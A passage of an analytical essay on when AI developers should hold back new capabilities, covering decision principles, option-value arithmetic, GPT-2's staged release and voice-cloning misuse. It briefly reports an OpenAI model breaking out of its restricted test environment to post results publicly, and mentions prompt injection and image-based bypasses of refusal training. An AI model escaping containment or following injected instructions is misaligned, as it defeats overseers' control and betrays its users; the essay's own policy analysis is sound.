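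### Which AI releases meet Gardiner's conditions

An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that governments should regulate by maximin, because it carries a meaningful risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify well. That may be true of AI as a whole, but individual releases differ a lot.

The principle best fits the decision to publish the weights of a model that could help someone start an epidemic. The outcome is unacceptable, and no one can check the specialists' estimates of its probability. The condition about gains is disputed. If the developer already hosts the model, withholding the weights deprives users only of what hosted access doesn't offer, such as private use and adaptation to neglected languages. Whether someone accepts the principle here will depend on whether they consider these benefits small.

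An agent that finds and exploits software flaws meets two of the conditions of Gardiner's principle. A successful attack on a country's infrastructure could be catastrophic, and most of the available figures on its likelihood are assumptions. But defenders have a lot to gain from the same agent, so the principle does not support withholding it from everyone, though it might support withholding it from the general public.

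Voice cloning fails two of Gardiner's conditions. The theft of a family's savings is a serious harm but not the kind of outcome Gardiner had in mind, and people who have lost their speech care a great deal about the benefits. An image editor that can make sexual pictures of real people fails a different condition, because such tools already had a record of harm by 2024 and the odds are no longer unknown. Failing that condition does not make the release acceptable, since a developer can justify withholding this function by an ordinary comparison of harms and benefits, without a special principle for unknown risks.

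Few releases of a new modality will therefore meet all of Gardiner's conditions. The principle applies mostly when a very capable model is released in a way the developer cannot reverse.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that there is no good time to control a technology. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes his best-known sentence, which begins: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, he continued, change has become expensive and slow. Collingridge called this a dilemma but never set it out as a formal argument. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, did so, roughly as follows:

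1. A technology is either at an early stage or at a late one.
2. At an early stage, nobody knows what should change.
3. At a late stage, people know what should change, but changing it is costly and slow.
4. People who want to control a technology therefore lack either the knowledge or the means.

According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the second premise holds because young technologies are still changing, and their effects become evident only as people turn them into products and use them on a large scale. The third premise holds because by then the technology is, in Collingridge's words, "part of the whole economics and social fabric" (quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018).

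The second premise is too strong. OpenAI foresaw that people would use Voice Engine for impersonation, and it named safeguards against this. It could not foresee how often this would happen or how well the safeguards would work. A developer can therefore prepare for some harms early, though it will not know which deserve the most effort.

People use the dilemma to argue both for releasing by default and for waiting by default. Those who favour release say a developer will never discover what is wrong with a capability it keeps in the laboratory, while those who favour waiting say the developer may be unable to act on what it discovers after release. To satisfy both, a developer needs a period when enough people use the capability to reveal its effects and the developer can still change it easily.

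A developer that releases open weights loses control of them on the first day, so it has no period in which it can withdraw the capability. A hosted product has such a period, but it may be short. By March 2024, several start-ups were selling voice cloning, and any one of them could have closed its own service without removing the capability from public use.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, gave the opposite of the precautionary principle its best-known defence. In the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, he proposes that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm to society. His reasoning runs as follows:

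1. People make technologies safe mainly by trial and error.
2. Trial and error requires real use, including some failures.
3. A rule that demands proof of safety in advance prevents that use.
4. The default should therefore be to allow an invention and deal with problems as they arise.

In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer points to planes, trains and cars, which were dangerous at first and became safer because engineers learned from failures. Howell (2024) applies similar reasoning to generative AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*. Howell argues that regulation based on managing known risks cannot prevent harms that nobody could have known about, so some harm is inevitable while society learns.

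Permissionless innovation is a less radical position than the slogan suggests. According to the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), most people who use the phrase mean that innovators should have more freedom, and few of them want to abolish any laws. The exception for serious harm also allows some restrictions in advance.

But that exception rarely helps with a new modality. The R Street Institute's *Bucking the ‘mother, may I?’ mentality* puts the burden of proof on those who want precautionary limits, while the Wingspread statement puts it on those who want to proceed. When a capability has no record, neither side can prove its case, so whoever bears the burden loses. The first principle then leads to releasing everything and the second to releasing nothing, regardless of what the developer does know.

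The argument from trial and error also depends on people noticing failures and being able to trace their causes. This is true of aircraft, because a crash is hard to miss and investigators can examine the wreckage. It is much less true of a cloned voice on the telephone. The victim may never learn which company's software the caller used, so the company may not find out about the failure.

Unlike passengers on early aircraft, who chose to fly, a person who answers a scammer's call has not agreed to take part in an experiment. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson criticizes cost-benefit analysis in general for adding up gains and losses without accounting for who bears them or whether those people accepted the risk.

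Thierer's argument is about what governments should permit, so a developer could agree with all of it and still choose to hold back its own product.

### Releasing a weak version early

AI companies have an argument of their own for early release, which is that mistakes cost less while the technology is weak. OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the reasoning:

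1. AI improves gradually, so the next system will resemble the current one.
2. Real use reveals risks that theory and laboratory tests miss.
3. Lessons from the current system will therefore help to make the next one safe, and society will have time to adapt.
4. Developers should therefore release systems step by step as they improve.

OpenAI says it used to expect advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump. If that were so, developers would learn little about the dangerous system from today's systems, and could practise only by treating weak systems with more caution than they warranted. The company says it took this approach in 2019, when it initially withheld GPT-2.

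Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he said OpenAI's post subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The post does say that OpenAI may limit a system to trusted users or keep it in a constrained environment if the risks become unacceptable, but not what evidence would lead it to do so. Brundage's complaint is about what happens when the evidence is unclear, as it always is with a new capability.

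The first premise is also weaker for a new modality than for a better chatbot. Even if AI as a whole improves smoothly, a system that starts to speak or operate a computer exposes people to a kind of harm that the previous system could not cause. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models and different training methods are useful but not definitive.

Anthropic made a more specific case in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The model looked at screenshots, worked out where to click, and moved the cursor or typed. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* argues that releasing this skill early was safer than releasing it late:

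1. Computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply abilities it already has.
2. The current model's abilities did not present catastrophic risks. Anthropic had tested it and found that it needed only AI Safety Level 2, the company's existing standard of protection.
3. Future models might present such risks, and computer use could make them worse.
4. It was therefore better to find the safety problems of computer use with the current model than to add the skill for the first time to a dangerous one.

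This is a good argument if somebody will give capable models control of computers anyway. Anthropic does not defend that assumption, but it was reasonable because Anthropic already had a competitor to compare itself with. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, Claude scored 14.9%, the next-best model scored 7.7%, and people generally score 70–75%.

The low score limited both the danger and what Anthropic could learn. Criminals have little use for an agent that fails at most tasks, so a lack of abuse would be weak evidence of what they would do with one that succeeded. Lessons about prompt injection, which Anthropic already knew about, apply better to stronger agents. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to make the model disobey its user. Attackers can try this on a weak agent too, and defences that fail there are unlikely to be enough for a stronger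 one.

A company can also repeat the argument at every release. In March 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering computer use on Macs, with Claude asking permission before accessing a new application. Seventeen months after the first release, the company still described computer use as "early" compared with Claude's other abilities, and still hoped to learn from users what needed attention. It may have been right both times. But the 2024 argument depended on how much damage the model could do, which a comparison with Claude's other abilities doesn't measure. A developer that justifies releases by their low stakes has to assess those stakes again each time.

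A developer can learn from use without a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked on its own for long periods. Limited, monitored use inside the company revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards based on those failures, and then restored limited access. The company presents this as support for iterative deployment, and it does support a cautious version in which access stays narrow until the developer has dealt with the failures it found.

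### What the option to wait is worth

The arguments so far treat waiting as caution and release as a way of learning. Economists have shown that waiting can be valuable even to someone who does not mind risk, provided that information arrives in the meantime. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point in 1974 about developing natural land, and Henry made it the same year, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, about a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests.

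Planners deciding whether to build a road through a forest often replace the uncertain future benefit with its average and build if the total is positive. Henry proved that this method leads planners to make irreversible decisions too often. It ignores the fact that planners can still build the road later if they wait and the news is good, but cannot restore the forest if they fell it and the news is bad. Arrow and Fisher called the value of keeping this choice open quasi-option value. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and, as the OECD notes, an opportunity to learn more.

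Suppose, for example, that a capability brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 10% chance of being harmful, in which case releasing it causes a one-time loss of 200. A full release cannot be undone. A developer that holds or caps the capability in the first period drops it if it turns out to be harmful, and otherwise releases it fully in the second.

| Choice in the first period | Calculation | Expected value |
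|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 200 | 0 |
| Hold, and the truth emerges meanwhile | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Hold, and nothing emerges | Release in the second period would be worth 10 − 20, so the developer never releases | 0 |
| 5% cap that reveals the truth, if loss scales with use | 0.5 − 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 | 8.5 |
| 5% cap that reveals the truth, if loss does not scale | 0.5 − 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 10 | −10.5 |

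The quasi-option value here is 9, the difference in value between a hold during which the truth emerges and one during which it doesn't. The best default therefore depends on where the information comes from and whether a cap limits the loss. If the truth will emerge anyway, the developer should hold. If only use can reveal it, the developer should cap the release when the loss scales with use. But when even a small release risks the whole loss, a cap is the worst choice in the table, because it gives up most of the first period's benefit without reducing the size of the loss.

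The ranking also depends on the assumed 10% chance of harm. If the truth will emerge even without a release, full release beats a hold when the chance of harm is below about 5.3%, because the benefit lost by waiting exceeds the expected loss avoided. If only use reveals the truth and the loss grows with the size of the release, a capped release is better than never releasing as long as the chance of harm is below 52.5%. A developer that doesn't know whether the chance is 10% or 40% can therefore be fairly confident in a cap, provided it is right about those two conditions.

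#### Where the information comes from

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, in which only development produces the information. Their example of dependent learning is offshore oil, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Biologists, by contrast, can research the medicinal value of wild plants without clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often the more relevant case for environmental decisions, since the main uncertainty usually concerns the damage, which scientists can study separately from the development.

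AI developers have reasons both to wait and to learn by release. Before release, they can use experiments and red teams to learn what a capability makes possible, but not how many people will misuse it.

One developer can also learn from another's release. OpenAI could do this while holding back Voice Engine, so it gained information and lost little by waiting. This works only if another developer releases first. If every company had held back its voice cloner in the hope of learning from the others, none would have learned how often people misuse one. Holding a capability back while nobody runs experiments and nobody else releases anything (the third row of the table) is worth no more than releasing it immediately.

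Under dependent learning, the decision depends on how much use the developer needs in order to learn. Fisher and Hanemann discuss a model in which any development, however little, reveals everything. They point out that if information builds up gradually instead, a larger amount of development may be best. The 5% cap in the example rests on the convenient assumption that 5% is enough. If a 5% release reveals nothing, the developer has lost 0.5 on average and knows no more than it did before.

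#### Whether a cap limits the loss

In the example, the cap is better for the developer than never releasing as long as the loss under the cap stays below 95, a little under half of the full 200. Fraud by voice cloning seems likely to meet this condition, since fewer users should mean fewer scams. But the number of users is only a rough guide to harm, because criminals may sign up for a new tool sooner than others. If a cap admits 5% of the public but half of the people who would cause harm, the expected loss in the first period is 10 and the cap as a whole is worth −0.5.

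A developer can prevent this by choosing its users, as OpenAI did with Voice Engine, but then it learns little about the people it has kept out. The cap in the fourth row of the table has to keep the loss small while still showing whether the capability is harmful, and choosing users carefully helps only with the first. Admitting strangers but limiting how much each can do is a better compromise for harms that build up with use, such as spam or fraud.

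A cap does little against other harms. One user may be enough to start an epidemic or leak a model's weights. An agent can also get past the cap by itself. During an internal test, the long-running OpenAI model broke out of its restricted environment and posted its results on a public website, where other people used them before the company could take them down. The results were harmless, but the company had not intended to share them with outsiders.

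#### Whose loss it is

The loss of 200 in the example should include only marginal risk. If substitutes would cause half of that loss anyway, full release is worth 20 − 10 = 10, slightly more than waiting to learn the truth.

The example also counts all gains and losses equally, no matter who they fall on. A company deciding for itself has reason to count all of its own revenue, but to count a stranger's loss only to the extent that lawsuits, regulation or bad publicity make the company bear it. Full release is worth nothing to society as a whole, but if the company expects to bear a quarter of the loss, it would value full release at 15 and waiting for the truth at 9, so it would release at once.

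## Holding back a whole capability: text generation and voice cloning

Some companies have held back a capability even though most of the harm would have fallen on strangers. OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI later held back voice cloners, while ElevenLabs released one. Enough time has passed to compare what these companies feared with what happened.

### GPT-2 and the fear of mass-produced text

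GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. It could continue a given opening for a page or more, though not reliably. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

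OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. Nobody could say how often this would happen, because no earlier model had written this well. On 14 February 2019, the company announced that it would withhold the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and published a version less than a tenth of that size.

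OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but expected that withholding it would mean fewer did so at first, giving the field time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss its strategy publicly again after six months, but did not say what finding would end the hold.

The EFF, an American digital-rights group, warned against hinting at dangers without evidence, and thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better even if it was right to withhold the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate. The EFF's complaint applies whenever a company withholds a capability as a precaution, because it does so without proof of the danger. But the company can use the delay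 to look for evidence, as OpenAI did.

### What OpenAI learned in nine months

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes so that it could study the smaller versions before deciding whether to release the larger ones. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

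| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility (out of 10) | Main reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score published | Researchers could experiment with a weaker model |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Many others could already train an equivalent |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | Little sign of misuse, and many useful applications |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | Little more credible than the August version, and no strong evidence of misuse |

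OpenAI drew opposite conclusions from the Cornell research at different times. In August, it reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, and said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In November, it said the credibility scores made it more inclined to release the full model, because that model scored only 0.19 points higher than the one already public.

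The August comparison was with real journalism, and the November comparison was with OpenAI's own previous release. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the May version. A developer that always compares a model with the last one it published will find that each step adds little. A moving baseline causes the same problem for estimates of marginal risk.

The average score also understates what a propagandist would gain. Solaiman and colleagues report that the full model's advantage over the August version was mostly in its best outputs, and a propagandist can generate twenty articles and publish only the best three.

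A second group of partners, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and the models produced propaganda for each ideology. This was direct evidence that extremists could misuse GPT-2, but OpenAI went ahead with the release. It had said in August that a partner's findings could change its plans, without saying how bad those findings would have to be.

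OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. The company did not consider this accurate enough to use alone. On a website where 100 of every 10,000 posts come from a machine, a detector that judges 95% of each kind correctly would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so about five in six of its flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, the low end of what OpenAI thought a working system would need, it would flag about 100 machine-written posts and 10 human ones.

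The evidence on actual misuse was the weakest. OpenAI's staff watched public forums where people organise harassment and spread disinformation. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical skill, and it had declined by May. They found no malicious code or large-scale misuse. But Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals this way. OpenAI also did not release the full model until November, less than three months after the next largest. The forums therefore gave little evidence of what people would do with the full model once they had it.

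By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. One student at the Technical University of Munich planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. By November, others had released larger language models than GPT-2, so the delay offered less protection. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

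### Whether the GPT-2 hold was a mistake

OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse, but it was several years early. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes criminals who use chatbots to write emails in the style of a company's chief executive, scripts for romance scams, and thousands of different conversations with potential investors. These are versions of the impersonation and phishing on OpenAI's 2019 list. Its fear of disinformation also partly came true. OpenAI's threat reports from 2025 describe covert influence operations that used ChatGPT to write posts and comments, most of which reached few real people.

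These criminals and propagandists had much better tools than GPT-2. A scammer needs software that stays on the subject and answers what the victim has just written, but GPT-2 often failed to keep a single article consistent. In November 2019, OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as models became more reliable, and this prediction was more accurate than the original warning.

So the nine-month delay probably prevented little harm, but it also caused little inconvenience. Programmers and writers could already use the smaller versions for tasks such as completing code and correcting grammar, and those who needed the full model waited less than a year. Given what OpenAI knew in February 2019, a short delay was a reasonable choice, even though little went wrong afterwards.

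The delay was less successful as a way of learning. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI wanted time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and for society to adapt. The company used the time for the first two. But it learned almost nothing about how often people would misuse a good text generator, because few people had one. It learned more about misuse when it began to host its models. OpenAI later wrote that it had been slower to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy. Such gaps are hard to find by watching forums.

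OpenAI also chose the outside researchers who studied the unreleased model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends that a neutral board choose such researchers in future, since they may worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results. The Middlebury group did publish unflattering results, so the worry may not have affected this case, but a board would have made the evidence easier to trust.

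### Voice cloning with and without a hold

Several companies could clone voices by early 2023. OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022. In January 2023, Microsoft announced VALL-E, which imitated a speaker from three seconds of audio, but did not release it. In June, Meta announced a similar system called Voicebox and withheld the model and its code, citing the risk of misuse.

While these systems stayed in the laboratory, ElevenLabs opened a public test of its voice-cloning tool in January 2023 and announced $2 million in funding the same day, Harrison Dupré reported in *Startup Shocked When 4Chan Immediately Abuses Its Voice-Cloning AI*. Anyone could use the tool without paying or giving a name. The following Sunday, users of the anonymous message board 4chan posted clips of cloned celebrity voices, including Emma Watson's and Joe Rogan's, making racist remarks, Vice found. On Monday,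 a week after the launch, ElevenLabs acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases".

ElevenLabs reacted quickly. By 1 February, it had announced that it would stop free users from cloning voices, publish a tool for detecting generated audio and ban accounts reported for harmful content (Tech Newsday, *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse*, 2023).

This episode seems to give only limited support to learning by release. ElevenLabs learned from a week of public use what it might not have learned from months of private testing, but the lesson was unsurprising. The company did not need a week of evidence to require a payment card before letting strangers copy voices, and OpenAI foresaw impersonation without any public release. ElevenLabs also learned only about people who wanted an audience. Journalists found the 4chan users' clips within a day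 because the users published them, and would not have found a fraudulent telephone call that way.

Other fakes soon followed. *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (Lajka, 2023) describes a doctored video in which President Biden appears to attack transgender people. The video received hundreds of thousands of views. Most Twitter users recognised that Biden was unlikely to have said it, but some appeared to believe it.

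### The Biden robocall

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a voice like Biden's urged them to skip the state's primary and save their votes for November. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported for Bloomberg that investigators traced the voice to ElevenLabs.

Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, removed the background noise and silence from a recording, split it into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech generators. It concluded that the caller had almost certainly used a generator from the start-up ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs then suspended the account of the person who had made the recording.

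The case tested all three safeguards ElevenLabs had added after its first week. By 2024, users had to pay for cloning with a credit card, but this did not deter the caller. The detection tool failed on the available evidence. When Murphy and colleagues gave it the telephone recording, it put the likelihood that ElevenLabs had generated the audio at 2%, compared with 84% for Pindrop's cleaned version. A moderator on the company's support forum explained that the tool worked only on the original file, which people who receive a telephone call don't have. ElevenLabs was able to ban the account, but only after the calls had gone out.

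ElevenLabs could at least identify and suspend the account because it hosted the model.

Before the suspension became public, the company's chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, said that 99% of the uses it saw were positive. But ElevenLabs had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous twelve months, so if the remaining 1% of uses produced 1% of the audio, they would amount to more than a year of continuous speech. Five of the company's 40 employees worked on moderation.

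### The FBI's first count

The FBI published the first official American count of losses to AI-related crime in April 2026, more than three years after ElevenLabs launched (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). For 2025, it recorded 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893,346,472.

| Type of crime | Losses in complaints that mention AI | How criminals use AI, according to the FBI |
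|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million | Large numbers of varied conversations; fake videos and voices of celebrities and executives |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | Emails that imitate company officials; cloned voices that ask for payments |
| Confidence and romance scams | $19.0 million | Fake profiles and scripts; cloned voices of relatives in distress |
| Employment fraud | $12.6 million | Fake or altered voices in online job interviews |

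The count covers much more than voice cloning. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses, and the FBI does not separate scams that used a cloned voice from those that used a chatbot. The closest figure for voice cloning is the slightly over $5 million lost to "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. That is less than 1% of the total, although cloned voices probably contributed to losses in other categories.

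A complaint is labelled "AI related" if it mentions AI. The count could therefore include a victim who put money into a fake AI company, even if the fraudster used no AI. It also misses victims who never realised that they were talking to a machine. Americans lost more than $8 billion to investment fraud in total, and the FBI takes the gap between that figure and the AI-related losses as a sign that many victims do not recognise AI's role. This is plausible, but the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

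beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America put losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. This is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation also estimates that the true cost of all online crime is just over seven times what victims report. The $6.3 billion therefore appears to be the FBI's count adjusted for general under-reporting, not separate evidence about AI. The same adjustment would put losses to distress scams at about $35 million.

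We can't tell from these numbers whether ElevenLabs should have waited. The FBI does not record which company's software a criminal used, and it has no comparable figure for the years before 2025. Its dollar figures also can't measure the harm done by a fake political call or a racist clip in somebody else's voice. They do suggest that the scam people most associate with voice cloning costs American victims millions or tens of millions of dollars a year. OpenAI had no such estimate when it decided to hold Voice Engine back.

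### What became of OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI held back only one part of Voice Engine, the ability to copy a new voice, and from late 2023 it let a few partners use that too. According to OpenAI, the model already powered ChatGPT's voices in September 2023, and two months later developers could use it with six preset voices based on recordings by actors.

In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to voice cloning under the name Custom Voices, but only for eligible customers, for safety reasons. By late 2026, anyone with access to OpenAI's API could create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent, but copying a voice from a recording still required the company's approval and the speaker's recorded consent. OpenAI rejected any recording that departed from the consent script, and the voice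 in the sample had to match the voice in the consent statement.

This split matches the risk fairly well, because a voice that belongs to nobody is of little use for impersonating a particular person. But a user could still describe a famous voice in writing without naming its owner. OpenAI forbids requests to imitate a real person, and it would have to notice such a description to enforce the rule.

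In 2024, OpenAI set two conditions for a wide release: a consent check and a list of prominent people whose voices nobody may copy. It has met the first, but its instructions for customers do not mention the second. The list may matter less while speakers have to give consent and OpenAI approves each customer. But customers apply through the sales team, so outsiders cannot tell how many applicants OpenAI rejects for safety reasons and how many it rejects because they would not spend enough.

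OpenAI had also asked the rest of society for four changes, and the results are mixed:

- **An end to voice authentication at banks.** This had not happened everywhere by July 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voice print as proof of identity.
- **Policies to protect people's voices.** Tennessee passed a law of this kind in March 2024, shortly before OpenAI made its request.
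- **Public education.** The FBI and the American Bankers Association's foundation published a guide to spotting deepfake scams in September 2025.
- **Better ways of tracing where audio comes from.** OpenAI tells its customers to preserve watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify generated audio. The robocall showed how much harder it is to trace a sound once someone has played it over the telephone.

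OpenAI could not make banks or legislators act, and it widened access without waiting for all of them to do so. Holding back its voice cloning probably had little effect on how quickly they acted. By March 2024, when OpenAI published its requests, ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning for more than a year, so banks had reason to act whatever OpenAI did.

### The substitutes objection

The usual argument against holding back a capability is that a criminal who cannot get one company's voice cloner will use another's, so holding it back does not reduce the harm and deprives honest users of a useful tool.

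There is good evidence for the objection's claim that substitutes exist. Lajka reports that in February 2023, Associated Press journalists took a few minutes to imitate the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence with a free online model. A year later, Pindrop had collected more than 100 speech generators that people commonly used to make deepfakes. But the objection also assumes that everyone who would misuse the withheld tool is willing and able to find another.

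*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this assumption mathematically. It focuses on how long each of three groups would need to find a substitute if a developer withheld its system. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal an AI model or build one. Opportunists misuse whatever is easy to get. Defenders use the capability to protect people.

Commey assumes that a group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year. Its average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the system helps a group only if it would otherwise still be waiting. If the capability is worth q to the group, then

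added capability after t years = q × e^(−λt)

In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait an average of about 13 and 17 months for a substitute. After one year, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would still have none. If the capability is equally useful to both groups, a release therefore helps the defenders more. For opportunists, λ is near zero, so nearly all of them would still have no substitute, and a release gives them almost the full value of the capability.

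The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, a release adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real system.

Commey's conclusion is close to the usual objection when an adversary already has a substitute. Withholding the system then takes nothing from that adversary and may deprive defenders of a tool. Doing so is justified only if the misuse by opportunists that it prevents, together with any lasting damage, outweighs what defenders and other users lose.

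#### Whether a hold buys time

Companies often defend a hold as a way to give others time to prepare. Commey's model includes a version of this, in which chosen defenders get the system early and everyone else gets it after τ years. If defenders put protection in place at a rate μ and adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ, the chance that protection comes first is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

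Suppose protection takes two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (λ = 4). A one-year delay then succeeds only 11% of the time, and a longer delay would barely improve the odds, because adversaries usually finish before protection is ready, within the first few months.

Substitutes for Voice Engine were on sale before OpenAI made its requests to banks, so holding it back could not give banks a head start over criminals. Delaying GPT-2 had a better chance of working, since nobody had published an equivalent of the full model when the delay began. But the delay was supposed to allow time for a reliable detector, and OpenAI did not have one after nine months.

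#### How well the model fits these cases

Voice cloning violates several of the model's assumptions, which Commey states openly. The model assumes that each group finds substitutes independently and at a steady rate, but ElevenLabs gave everybody one on the same day. It also treats access as all or nothing, but a teenager on 4chan would find a web page much easier to use than a free program that has to be installed. Finally, it assumes that the developer commits to a policy in advance, which OpenAI did not do with Voice Engine.

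The options Commey compares also differ from those OpenAI had. The most restrictive is controlled access through a hosted service, and the others all end with the publication of open weights. The model therefore doesn't cover a company's choice between no release and a hosted product with a consent check.

Another difference is that hardly anyone protects the public by cloning voices. Commey's argument for release depends mostly on the benefit to defenders, so it suits software security, where attackers and the people who repair flaws can use the same tool to find them. A hold on voice cloning mostly hurts patients, translators and film-makers, and their loss counts, but it does not make anyone else less safe.

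For these reasons, the part of the model about opportunists is the most relevant to voice cloning. Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of inputs. Controlled access was the best policy in 2.5% of the combinations with the lowest opportunistic misuse and in 38.2% of those with the highest. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs. When Commey widened all the ranges, the overall share for controlled access rose from 18% to 32%. Still, the difference between 2.5% and 38.2% shows that the substitutes objection is weaker for harms people commit on impulse because a tool is at hand than for harms that take skill and planning.

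### What a hold can achieve when rivals release

A company that holds back a capability other companies already sell cannot keep it from the public, but it can avoid adding another convenient source. The early abuse of voice cloning suggests that convenience matters. Free software was available by February 2023, but the clips that made the news came from a web page that people could use without paying or giving a name. Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, told Murphy and colleagues that ElevenLabs' detector was one of the first he tried on a suspicious recording, because so many people used the company's software. If forgers choose the easiest tool to use, a voice cloner inside a product as popular as ChatGPT could have attracted many who would not have looked for one elsewhere. This is an inference from fakes that people noticed, and careful criminals may behave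 differently.

Holding back a capability can also persuade others to wait, at least for a while. The student in Munich kept his copy of GPT-2 private, and OpenAI noted in August 2019 that Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had adopted similar staged releases. These researchers had little to lose from a delay. A start-up whose only product is the capability is less likely to be persuaded, and other voice-cloning companies could win customers without OpenAI's permission.

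The time gained by holding back a capability depends on how fast others can copy it. Several groups took about six months to copy GPT-2. Commey cites July 2026 tests by the British government's AI Security Institute in which leading open-weight models matched the cybersecurity skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Other capabilities may take more or less time to copy, but a developer that expects a hold to give society years to prepare needs a reason to think its own case is different.

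The company can also use the time to watch its rivals and launch with better safeguards. ElevenLabs' experience showed that requiring a payment card and offering a detector were not enough. OpenAI's consent statement addresses the problem more directly. A fraudster could fake the victim's statement with another company's voice cloner, but would then have little need for OpenAI's. The check still stops people who would have found OpenAI's tool the easiest to use, and these are the people a hold by a single company can affect.

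Holding back a capability also deprives honest users of it, and a company can reduce that harm by making exceptions. During the preview of Voice Engine, OpenAI gave access to doctors at a hospital group in Rhode Island. They restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. OpenAI's 2026 published rules would make this difficult, because a patient who can no longer speak clearly cannot read out the consent statement in the voice she wants to recover.

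## Holding back one function and releasing the rest

OpenAI released preset voices for ChatGPT but held back the ability to copy new ones. It has also limited the use of faces in its image generator, DALL·E 2, and of people's likenesses in its video generator, Sora.

The main argument for holding back only one function is that most people never need it, so the developer gives up little of the benefit of a full release. People who do need the function can also say what they are missing. Blind people who lost a feature of an OpenAI product in 2023 could tell the company exactly what they wanted back, which is much harder to do for a product that nobody outside the company has tried.

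### Refusals, filters and missing data

In refusal training, a developer shows the model forbidden requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests. The ability is still in the model, so an unusual request may bring it out. When OpenAI prepared GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, it tested whether forbidden requests would get through if sent as screenshots of text (*GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, 2023).

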